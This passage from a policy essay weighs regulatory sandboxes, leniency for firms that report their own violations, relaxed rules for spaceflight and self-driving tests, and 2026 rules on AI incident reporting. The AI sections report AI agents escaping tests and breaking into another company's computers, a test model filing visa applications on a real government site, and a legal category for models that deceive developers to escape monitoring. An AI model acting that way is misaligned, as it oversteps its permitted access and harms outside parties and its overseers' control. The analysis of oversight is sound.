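Cornelli and colleagues compared early entrants with later ones, which removes some of this bias because the regulator eventually admitted both groups. This comparison cannot show how relief would affect firms that never applied or that the regulator rejected. Firms may also time their entry for when they are ready to grow, and growth brings both funding and complaints.

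The samples are also small. The UK regulator received 146 applications to the first two groups of its sandbox and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test (*Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report*, 2017). If 40 firms each had 500 customers and one customer in 10,000 normally suffered a serious loss, researchers would expect two such losses. Doubling the risk would raise the expected number to four, but even if the sandbox had changed nothing, four or more would occur by chance about one time in seven.

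### A design that could answer the question

A regulator could score every application and admit to the sandbox all those above a cutoff set in advance. If the cutoff were 60 out of 100, firms that scored 59 and 61 should be much alike, except that only one got in. If customers of firms just above the cutoff suffered more harm than customers of firms just below it, the sandbox would be the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

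This comparison would work only if officials did not help favoured firms past the admission threshold. The regulator would also have to follow the rejected firms and measure harm in the same way for both groups, perhaps from complaints to an independent ombudsman. Some rejected firms would never launch their product, so researchers would need to count total harm as well as harm per customer. Otherwise, they would compare all the admitted firms with only the rejected firms confident enough to launch.

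The main obstacle is that a study would need many firms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in complaints from 2% of customers to 3%, it would need about 3,800 customers on each side of the cutoff if customers' experiences were unrelated. But the same mistakes can affect many customers of one firm. If differences between firms accounted for just 1% of the variation in complaints, and each firm had 500 customers, the study would need about 46 firms on each side. That is more than the UK tested in its first two groups combined, and they would all have to be close to the cutoff. Several regulators would probably have to use the same scoring system and pool their results.

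Even then, the comparison would measure the combined effect of relief, guidance and supervision. To isolate the effect of relief, a regulator could supervise every firm it admits and choose by lottery which ones also receive the waiver. The other firms would still have to follow the rule, and both groups would report the same information, so the difference in harm between them would measure the waiver's effect.

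## Whether leniency for firms that report problems makes them safer

Upstart sent its regulator test results because its no-action letter required them. Regulators can also wait until something goes wrong and then reduce the penalty for a firm that reports it. Fear of punishment discourages firms from reporting, so leniency can reveal problems that would otherwise stay hidden. But it also gives firms less reason to avoid the violation.

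The best evidence comes from American environmental law. Companies that reported their own violations complied better afterward, especially where inspectors kept watching them. In 2026, AI developers did not have to report most accidents during testing. In December, the White House told US agencies to look for ways to reward companies that voluntarily report cyber incidents.

### How much leniency a report needs

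Suppose a violation carries a $10 million fine, and the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering it. A firm that doesn't report a violation faces an expected fine of $1 million. The firm could spend $300,000 on a precaution that cuts the chance of a violation from 50% to 10%.

| Fine for a firm that reports | Does it report? | Expected cost of a violation | Saving from the precaution | Does it buy the precaution? |
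|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | No | $1 million | $400,000 | Yes |
| Just under $1 million | Yes | Just under $1 million | Almost $400,000 | Yes |
| Nothing | Yes | Nothing | Nothing | No |

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved that, in general, a regulator can get reports without weakening deterrence if firms that report pay about what they would have expected to pay by staying silent. Full immunity is more lenient than it needs to be to get reports, and it removes the deterrent.

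This assumes the firm already knows about the violation. If it has to pay for an audit to find out, a fine of just under $1 million gives it almost no reason to look. A regulator that wants firms to search for problems may have to offer a bigger discount and accept that they will take somewhat less care.

The right discount also depends on how likely the regulator is to discover a problem the firm doesn't report. If the chance is 1%, a silent firm expects to pay only $100,000, and the precaution saves it $40,000. That is too little for the firm to buy the precaution even without leniency, so leniency does little damage in this case.

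### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

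The FAA started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others in aviation can file reports.

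FAA rules generally prevent the agency from using a report to NASA against the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, such as from radar data, it can still put the violation on the person's record. However, it waives the fine or licence suspension if the person reported to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found to have broken the rules in the previous five years.

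The system has collected more than two million reports, and NASA issues alerts when reports point to a hazard. But nobody has measured how many accidents this has prevented. People choose whether to file, so a rise in reports may reflect more danger or just a greater willingness to report. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but better engines, training and collision-warning equipment also contributed.

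Pilots who escape a suspension still have a strong reason to be careful, because they are on the plane. An AI developer's staff are usually far from anyone their system harms, so a similar waiver could reduce their caution more than it reduces a pilot's.

The FAA's programme for airlines is a closer comparison. An airline can avoid a fine if it promptly discloses a violation, stops it immediately and fixes the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required checks for cracks in the fuselages of 46 aircraft. It then flew those aircraft on another 1,451 flights before finishing the checks, and an FAA supervisor let it. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine a year later, after two of its inspectors had complained. The disclosure gave the FAA the information it needed, but the supervisor did not enforce the condition that the airline stop the violation immediately.

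### Companies that report their own pollution

The EPA's Audit Policy, in place since 1996, waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find and report their own violations. The company must find the violation through its own audits or compliance system, disclose it within 21 days, and normally correct it within 60. It must also report the violation before an inspector or someone else would have found it. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify.

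The EPA can still make the company pay back what it saved by breaking the rule. Suppose a factory saves $400,000 by not running its filters and faces a $600,000 penalty on top of that. If it qualifies for leniency, it pays $400,000 instead of $1 million, so it gains nothing from leaving the filters off. Full immunity would let it keep the $400,000.

Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that facilities that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. The EPA and state regulators also inspected these facilities less, which seems to have been justified.

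The comparison cannot fully separate the policy's effect from differences between the companies that used it and those that didn't. A new manager, for example, might report old violations and also make improvements that would have happened without any leniency. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico also found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations companies disclosed tended to be minor, such as failures to file paperwork. Companies may therefore be willing to report minor violations while still hiding serious ones, such as leaks.

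In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel followed industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to follow through if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. Those that already had a poor record were also less likely to follow through, so leniency worked worst for the companies that most needed to improve.

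Short and Toffel's earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Immunity from prosecution also made reporting more likely. Leniency and enforcement thus worked better together than either would have alone, as expected from the example with the $10 million fine.

### Relief that asked for little in return

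The EPA offered a very different kind of relief in March 2020, when it announced that it did not expect to fine companies for missing routine monitoring and reporting because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Companies had to record what they missed and why, but they usually did not have to tell the EPA at the time. Pollution limits stayed in force, and the EPA asked companies to report equipment failures that might lead them to exceed those limits. The policy ended on August 31, 2020.

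In *The Effects of Increased Pollution on COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (2021), Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson compared counties that had many facilities on the EPA's register of toxic releases with counties that had few. They estimated that after the announcement, air pollution rose by about 12% in the first group relative to the second, and that the extra pollution increased COVID-19 cases and deaths.

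The timing makes these figures uncertain. The pandemic changed traffic, factory output and electricity use within a few weeks, and by different amounts in different places. If factories kept running in industrial counties while people elsewhere stopped driving, the gap would have widened even under normal enforcement. The estimates of cases and deaths are even less certain, because the virus was spreading through different counties at different times.

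Still, the direction fits the theory. Both policies reduced fines, but only the Audit Policy helped inspectors find out what was happening, because a company had to tell the EPA about a problem and fix it to get relief. The 2020 policy gave relief for not collecting pollution data, so a company that let its pollution rise was less likely to have a record of it.

### Which AI incidents developers had to report in 2026

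In 2026, an AI developer that had an accident during internal testing could often decide whether to tell anyone. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the United States has no broad legal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. The White House's voluntary framework for overseeing the most powerful models has no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*.

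California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define the same way. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an article in the online legal publication Lawfare, Arnold and Llerena (2026) identify a large gap in that definition.

Three of the definition's four categories apply only if someone has already suffered harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but the developer has to report this only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

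A model could therefore escape a test and break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, without clearly triggering any of the four. California officials decided that this breach fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Arnold and Llerena object that the laws get the order wrong, because officials would have to investigate to learn whether a model deceived anyone or increased the risk of catastrophe, and the report is supposed to give them the facts to start that investigation.

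The EU's rules are broader. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. But the Act excludes testing before release, so a developer could argue that it need not report an accident with an unreleased model. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation after such a report.

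Voluntary reporting may put honest developers at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that developers often disclosed escapes from testing weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

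### From a demand for reports to an offer of leniency

In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that this followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model in testing had filed incomplete visa applications on a real government website. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned against "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

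No new law backed the warning, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15. It asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle advanced AI, which gives it until mid-February 2027. Short and Toffel's results suggest that the October approach of threatening companies without inspecting them for compliance was a poor one.

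On November 12 the task force discussed two ideas that some accounts have conflated. One was national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, which Michael said were making progress. The other was a way for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) also distinguishes them. On this account, the possible leniency was for companies that attackers might target, and the discussion of developers was about standards.

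Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, claims that the task force advised agencies to limit liability for 12 months and that this would cover AI companies. Reuters mentions neither point. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) stresses that Reuters described a discussion, not an adopted rule or a new legal protection.

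On December 7, the White House sent agencies a memo on voluntary reporting of cyber threats. Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, reports that the White House told regulators to review their policies immediately and take lawful steps to encourage companies to share information. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*.

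The 12 months seem to be the time agencies have to act, not the length of any immunity. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes them as a deadline for agencies to prepare their measures. Until an agency acts, a company that reports an incident has no new protection from that agency.

It is also unclear whether AI developers would qualify when their own model caused the incident. The Korean article describes protection for any person or company, possibly including a developer, that voluntarily reports a weakness or incident to help repair or prevent damage. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) describes a memo aimed particularly at essential services such as power, water and health.

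An agency's promise of leniency, like a no-action letter, would not bind other agencies or victims. In November the Justice Department created a group to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). A developer deciding whether to report a problem would want to know whether that group could use the developer's disclosures.

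An existing law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, offers narrower protection. It protects companies from lawsuits over certain kinds of monitoring and over sharing technical information about threats, but it does not excuse a company for the breach itself. Congress let the law lapse and revived it more than once, most recently in September 2026, when it set a new expiry date of December 11. Banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend it to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). On December 8, Geller still described its expiry as a possibility.

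### Leniency that would keep AI developers careful

Whether a safe harbor protects only the report or also excuses the incident matters more than how long the protection lasts. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $5 million of damage to another company's systems, and a regulator could fine the developer $2 million. If the regulator waives the fine in exchange for a prompt report, the developer still faces a $5 million claim. If the safe harbor covered everything arising from the incident, the developer could pay nothing, and it would save no money by taking precautions against the next escape.

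Developers may still fear that a report will help victims sue. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says that reporting could expose companies to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national database of AI incidents, answers that taking part would help a company prove it had acted reasonably. Both could be right, since a report may help a company that fixed the problem and hurt one that ignored it. Lawmakers could keep the report out of court but let victims use the developer's logs and other records to prove the same facts. Developers would then have much less to fear from reporting but would still be liable for carelessness.

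Jeanmarie suggests making reports compulsory for the most serious events, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary for near-misses. Leniency suits near-misses best because there are few victims to compensate and a lot to learn. For serious events, a developer needs to fear being caught not reporting. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its AI law. If an unreported incident has a 5% chance of coming to light, the expected fine is at most $50,000, probably much less than a leading developer would lose from the bad publicity of reporting it.

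A reporting duty can also discourage developers from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that developers who must report only what a risk assessment reveals have a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it if the law sets no minimum standard for it. The EPA's pandemic policy had a similar flaw because it excused companies from checking for problems. A regulator could instead require certain tests and then be lenient about the problems they reveal.

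Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting developers combine their reports and remove names, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. This would work for near-misses, as it does in aviation. But a regulator that waives a fine needs to know which developer received the waiver, so that it can check that the developer fixed the problem and refuse leniency if it keeps making the same mistake.

Developers would have more reason to report problems, and to be careful, if outsiders were more likely to discover what went unreported. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbors for auditors and researchers who investigate AI systems in good faith and follow established good practice. These protections largely avoid the usual trade-off, because the people they cover did not build the system and have no violation of their own to hide. They would still need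 limits, since careless researchers can also do damage, and Brundage and colleagues do not want them to leave victims with nobody to sue.

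## Spacecraft and self-driving cars tested under lighter rules

Since 2004, US law has barred most rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft. From 2015, Arizona let companies test self-driving cars on public roads without applying for permission. Both policies gave a young industry room to experiment, and federal investigators examined a fatal test in each industry. In each case, the company relied on a trained person to operate or monitor the machine and had not planned properly for that person making a mistake.

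### The spaceflight learning period

The FAA regulates aircraft and also licenses commercial rocket launches. In the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, Congress barred it for eight years from proposing most safety rules for people on board. This "learning period" was meant to let companies try different designs before the government decided what a safe one looked like.

Passengers fly under informed consent. The company must tell them in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and that the government has not certified the vehicle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), passengers and companies also sign waivers giving up claims against each other and against the government. Passengers therefore lose much of the protection that lawsuits and rules would provide. Their remaining protection comes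 mainly from the company's fear that a crash would scare off customers, and from the standards of demanding buyers such as NASA, which requires designs for its own crews to carry an estimated risk of killing them of no more than 1 in 270.

The FAA can still make rules to protect everyone else. For example, it sets training and medical requirements for crews because a crew's mistakes can endanger people on the ground. It can also regulate a design feature or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or nearly done so. One accident, in 2014, has met that condition, and the FAA made no new rule afterwards.

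Some of the public's protection has since weakened too. *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026) reports that the FAA has dropped a rolling limit intended to reduce the danger to aircraft, as launches become more frequent. Airline passengers, unlike space tourists, have not agreed to this risk. After dropping the limit, the FAA proposed changing its rules on aborting flights and on reentry risks, and it plans a broader overhaul of launch licensing in 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*).

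### How SpaceShipTwo got its waivers

Scaled Composites built SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane, to carry tourists for Virgin Galactic. During reentry, its twin tail booms pivoted upward to slow and steady it. Locks held the tail down during the climb, and the copilot was supposed to release them at 1.4 times the speed of sound. On October 31, 2014, he released them at just over 0.8 times the speed of sound. The air forced the tail up and the craft broke apart, killing the copilot and seriously injuring the pilot. The debris hurt nobody on the ground.

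The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Scaled had never properly considered this mistake, although an FAA rule required companies seeking an experimental permit to identify hazards that could result from human error. The NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015) explains that Scaled's analysis counted pilot error only as a bad response to some other failure and assumed that trained pilots would always release the locks at the right time. Under that assumption, the tail could move by itself only if the mechanisms on both sides failed, which Scaled calculated would happen less than once in a million flights. But if a pilot released the locks early even once in 10,000 flights, the risk would be at least 100 times higher.

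The FAA granted the permit in 2012 and renewed it in May 2013. One of its engineers then raised questions, and a review team concluded that the analysis did not comply with the rule. The team recommended telling Scaled to fix the analysis or ask for a waiver. In July 2013, FAA managers instead issued a waiver that Scaled had not requested, without consulting Scaled's technical staff. They issued two more in 2014, the last 17 days before the crash.

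The FAA justified the first waiver by saying that Scaled ran its simulator at 1.4 times normal speed to train crews to react quickly, and that two chase planes would watch for problems. It had not checked that these safeguards were in place. The NTSB found that all the recorded team rehearsals for the fatal flight ran the rocket-powered climb at normal speed, and that only one chase plane flew that day. The FAA also relied on pilot training as a reason to excuse Scaled from analysing pilot error, although that analysis should have tested whether the training was enough.

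FAA staff told investigators about pressure to approve permits within the 120-day review period, and one described it as "political pressure". Managers also removed or rewrote staff questions that did not directly concern public safety, to reduce the burden on Scaled. The learning period did not require any of this, because the hazard-analysis rule was already in force. But in a craft with a crew, dangers to the people on board are hard to separate from dangers to the public, and managers anxious not to exceed the FAA's authority cut questions that might have helped with both.

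The waivers did not cause the original mistake. Scaled did the flawed analysis in 2011, after building the craft, and made its first rocket-powered flight before the first waiver. But the waivers removed a reason to look again during the nearly 16 months before the crash. A second look might also have missed the problem, since an FAA analyst had already accepted Scaled's approach once. Still, the problem could be fixed, as Virgin Galactic later showed by fitting a device that stops pilots from releasing the locks at the wrong time.

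Moral hazard is a poor explanation for this accident. The injured pilot was Scaled's own director of flight operations, and the company's managers and engineers knew that releasing the locks too early could destroy the craft, so Scaled had strong reasons to take care. But they did not expect a test pilot to make that mistake, and the FAA waived the rule that might have led them to guard against it.

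### Testing self-driving cars in Arizona and California

In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them, but the company obtained a California permit the following March. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how differently the two states treated testing around that time.

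| | Arizona | California |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with an operator in the car | No application | Permit required |
| Conditions | Ordinary traffic law | Operator training, earlier tests in controlled conditions |
| Reports to the state | None specific to testing | Crashes, and a yearly count of how often the system disengaged |
| Testing with nobody in the car | From March 2018, a written statement that the state did not verify | From April 2018, a stricter permit with remote monitoring |

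On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at around 45 mph. The system's label for her changed between vehicle, unknown object and bicyclist, and with each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

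Uber's self-driving system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm and to give the operator time to take over. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just reduce its severity. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Braking in time therefore depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

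The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The company had no safety division or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, partly to run more cars. It had cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. When they did check, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

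Uber had much less excuse than Scaled for missing the hazard. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators to expect people crossing mid-block. Nobody outside the company required it to explain what would happen if the software failed to recognise such a person while the operator was looking away.

The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. However, a California permit might not have prevented the death, because California required only one trained operator, and Uber's operator had completed the company's training programme. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had tested whether any state's rules made testing safer, and that counting disengagements could backfire if companies made their systems slower to hand control back to a person.

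Pennsylvania wrote its testing guidance after the Tempe crash, with Uber's practices in mind. Companies had to explain how they would deal with inattentive operators, and needed a second operator or enhanced training to test on roads with speed limits above 25 mph. The permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had one by late 2019. All six first had to supply more information or clarify their applications, which suggests the state was actually reading them.

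### What Uber and Arizona changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its right to test there a week later. When Uber resumed in December 2018, it drove only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in each car. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera now triggered a chime and a report to a supervisor.

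Uber also changed its own system's radar frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and removed the one-second delay. The new software accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere and kept a record of where an object had been. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new system began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The company created a separate safety department, but it expected a full safety management system to take another four to five years and sold the self-driving unit before then.

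These changes show that the hazards were fixable, and that a death led Uber to fix them when its earlier experience had not. As of November 2019, Arizona had not changed its rules for tests with an operator, so another company could still have tested the same way Uber had.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company had misrepresented its vehicles' safety. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators. California's permit system let the state halt Cruise's driverless operations quickly, although it did not prevent the injury or guarantee honest reporting.

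### Federal exemptions and the robotaxi record

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for vehicles, many of them written for cars with human drivers. It can exempt up to 2,500 of a company's vehicles a year from a standard, usually for two years. A company can qualify by showing that the vehicle would be at least as safe overall as one that complied. In 2020 NHTSA let Nuro leave mirrors and a windshield off its small delivery vehicles, which had no room for a driver, and required the company to report on how the vehicles performed.

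In 2025 NHTSA made vehicles built in the United States eligible for a separate exemption programme for research and demonstrations. That August it granted an exemption under the programme to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. The agency also announced plans to rewrite several standards for vehicles without manual controls, which would replace some case-by-case exemptions with general rules.

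The best crash evidence comes from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers in the same cities. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but companies have to report such crashes to NHTSA, which makes them hard to hide.

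These results are strong evidence that a self-driving service can be safer than human drivers, but much weaker evidence for light regulation. Waymo operated under California's permits as well as Arizona's looser rules, and the study followed a mature service, not early tests like Uber's. The study also covered too few miles to show much about deaths alone. At the US rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death over the distance Waymo covered.

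### Design rules and hazard analysis

A rule that requires mirrors does little for a car that no human drives, and waiving it barely reduces safety if the car's sensors work at least as well as mirrors. But a duty to work out how a machine could hurt someone applies to any design. If a regulator waives that duty, it loses the information it needs to decide whether waiving the mirror rule is safe.

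The Tempe crash shows how little design rules alone can guarantee. Uber's modified Volvo still met every federal standard that applied to it. Uber had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking, but no standard required that feature. A review of how the whole system could fail would have had to consider the disabled emergency braking, the one-second delay and the lone operator together.

Design rules can still be valuable where engineers already know a good remedy. Volvo's simulations suggested that its standard braking system might have prevented the Tempe crash or made it less severe, so a rule requiring companies to keep such a system on might have saved the woman's life. A hazard analysis can be worthless if nobody competent reviews it. Scaled's analysis included probabilities but left out the error that killed the copilot. The FAA engineer asked questions that exposed the weakness,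 but managers did not make Scaled answer them.

Supporters of the learning period have a good argument against early design rules. In 2004 the only private craft to have carried a person into space was SpaceShipOne, a piloted rocket plane with a feathering tail. Rules based on it would have been a poor fit for Blue Origin's later passenger capsule, which flies without a pilot and lands under parachutes. Early rules might also have required a feature that later needed changing, as SpaceShipTwo's locks did. This argument hardly applies to hazard analysis, because the company still chooses the design.

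They can also point out that few people have died. The Congressional Research Service counts 51 commercial missions with people on board by May 2025, and no passenger had been killed. Of the 36 suborbital flights among them, one ended in catastrophe, a rate of 2.8%. But 36 flights are too few to estimate the true risk precisely. One accident in 36 is consistent with a rate anywhere from below 0.1% to above 14%. Even a craft that just met NASA's limit of 1 in 270 would have about a one-in-eight chance of a fatal accident in 36 flights.

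The industry also shared less of what it learned than the name "learning period" suggests. In 2010 the FAA began building a database where companies could report mishaps and lessons from them. When the NTSB looked in 2015, the database held three entries, all from August 2010.

### Why the learning period has not ended

Congress has moved the end date again and again, sometimes by only a few months.

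| Extension passed | New end date |
|---|---|
| February 2012 | October 1, 2015 |
| September 2015 | April 1, 2016 |
| November 2015 | October 1, 2023 |
| September 2023 | January 1, 2024 |
| December 2023 | March 8, 2024 |
| March 2024 | May 11, 2024 |
| May 2024 | January 1, 2025 |
| December 2024 | January 1, 2028 |

If the current end date holds, a period planned for eight years will have lasted 23. Several of the extensions were short provisions in laws about other things. For example, SpaceRef's *FAA Extends Safety Regulations “Learning Period” for Commercial Human Spaceflight* reported that the September 2023 extension was part of a bill to keep the government open.

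The FAA did not ask for the most recent extensions. In 2023 it said that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework, and it set up a committee with company representatives to discuss possible rules. Payload's *Space Travel Needs More Time to Take Off, Companies Argue* describes SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic, which compete for customers, all asking a Senate committee for more time. Kevin McCarthy, a Republican congressman from California, proposed another eight years. The Alliance for Space Development, an advocacy group, asked for at least that long in *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*, and wanted to keep informed consent indefinitely. Future passengers had no comparable group arguing for rules, partly because most of them did not yet know they would fly.

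The companies' argument had some merit. A representative of the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, an industry group, told Aerospace America that when Congress extended the period in 2015, people expected much more progress by 2023. Figures from GAO, the government's auditor, support her. Companies made only six flights with people on board from 2018 to 2020, then 32 in the next three years. Regulators writing a rule in 2012, when the period was originally due to expire, would have had almost no flights to draw on.

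That is a reason to measure the period in flights instead of years. If Congress had set a limit of 50 flights with people on board, the relief would have continued through the slow years and ended by May 2025. In 2015 Congress ordered the FAA to report on measures that could show when the industry was ready for regulation, and it later received an independent assessment. But Congress never made the end date depend on either, so no result could end the relief or justify extending it.

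The pattern has exceptions. The EPA's pandemic policy, offered because of an emergency, ended after about five months, and Upstart gave up its no-action letter early, after the reviews that came with it had slowed its business. The learning period is closer to the forbearance that kept some insolvent thrifts open for years, because the companies receiving it have little reason to want it to end. The SANDBOX Act would at least limit each waiver to ten years, but Congress could extend that limit too.

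An accident does not automatically end regulatory relief. After SpaceShipTwo broke up, the FAA kept its policy and let the company correct the problem itself, although it had the power to regulate the feature that failed. Arizona suspended Uber's self-driving tests within days of its accident but did not change the rules for other companies.

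## What AI developers stand to lose when a test causes harm

The leading AI laboratories have a great deal to lose, unlike the owners of an insolvent thrift, who could gamble freely because they had nothing left. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan trillion-dollar stock market listings, according to The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?*. But wealth makes a company careful only if its owners would lose more from an accident than they expect to gain from the risk. In 2026, agents that the two companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers, which gives some idea of what a developer loses when a test goes wrong.

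### Thrifts, laboratories and start-ups

| | Insolvent thrift | Leading AI laboratory | AI start-up short of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' wealth at stake | None | Often hundreds of billions of dollars | Little cash, but shares that may become valuable |
| Who bears losses beyond it | Deposit insurer and taxpayers | Victims, perhaps taxpayers | Victims |
| Reward if a gamble succeeds | Solvency | A lead in a huge market | Survival |
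| Supervision | Examiners with legal powers, but too few of them | Outside evaluators, mostly on voluntary terms | Very little |

A rich laboratory could pay for most ordinary accidents, so the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to prevent them. That threat gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because even one of the world's most valuable companies is partly judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay for all the harm. Suppose a laboratory worth $300 billion runs a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 that a test will do $1 trillion of harm. Removing that risk would save society an average of $1 billion a year. It would save the owners only $300 million a year, because they can lose no more than their $300 billion, so they would refuse to spend $500 million a year on it.

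Victims might also recover much less than $300 billion. A young company's market value depends mostly on the profits investors expect it to make, and a catastrophe could wipe out those expectations just as the claims arrived.

A large enough potential gain can also outweigh the risk of losing everything. Suppose that skipping a safeguard gives a laboratory worth $300 billion an extra 2% chance of taking a $1 trillion market from a competitor, and a 1% chance of an accident that destroys the company. The owners' expected gain is $20 billion, and their expected loss is $3 billion. Society gains nothing if one company wins the market instead of another, but it still bears the harm from an accident.

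A start-up short of money is closer to the insolvent thrift. Suppose it has a 60% chance of running out of cash this year. Skipping a month of safety testing would bring in revenue sooner and cut that chance to 50%, but add a 1% chance of an accident that closes the company. The start-up's chance of survival would still rise from 40% to 49.5%. A profitable company unlikely to run out of money would gain almost nothing from the same shortcut.

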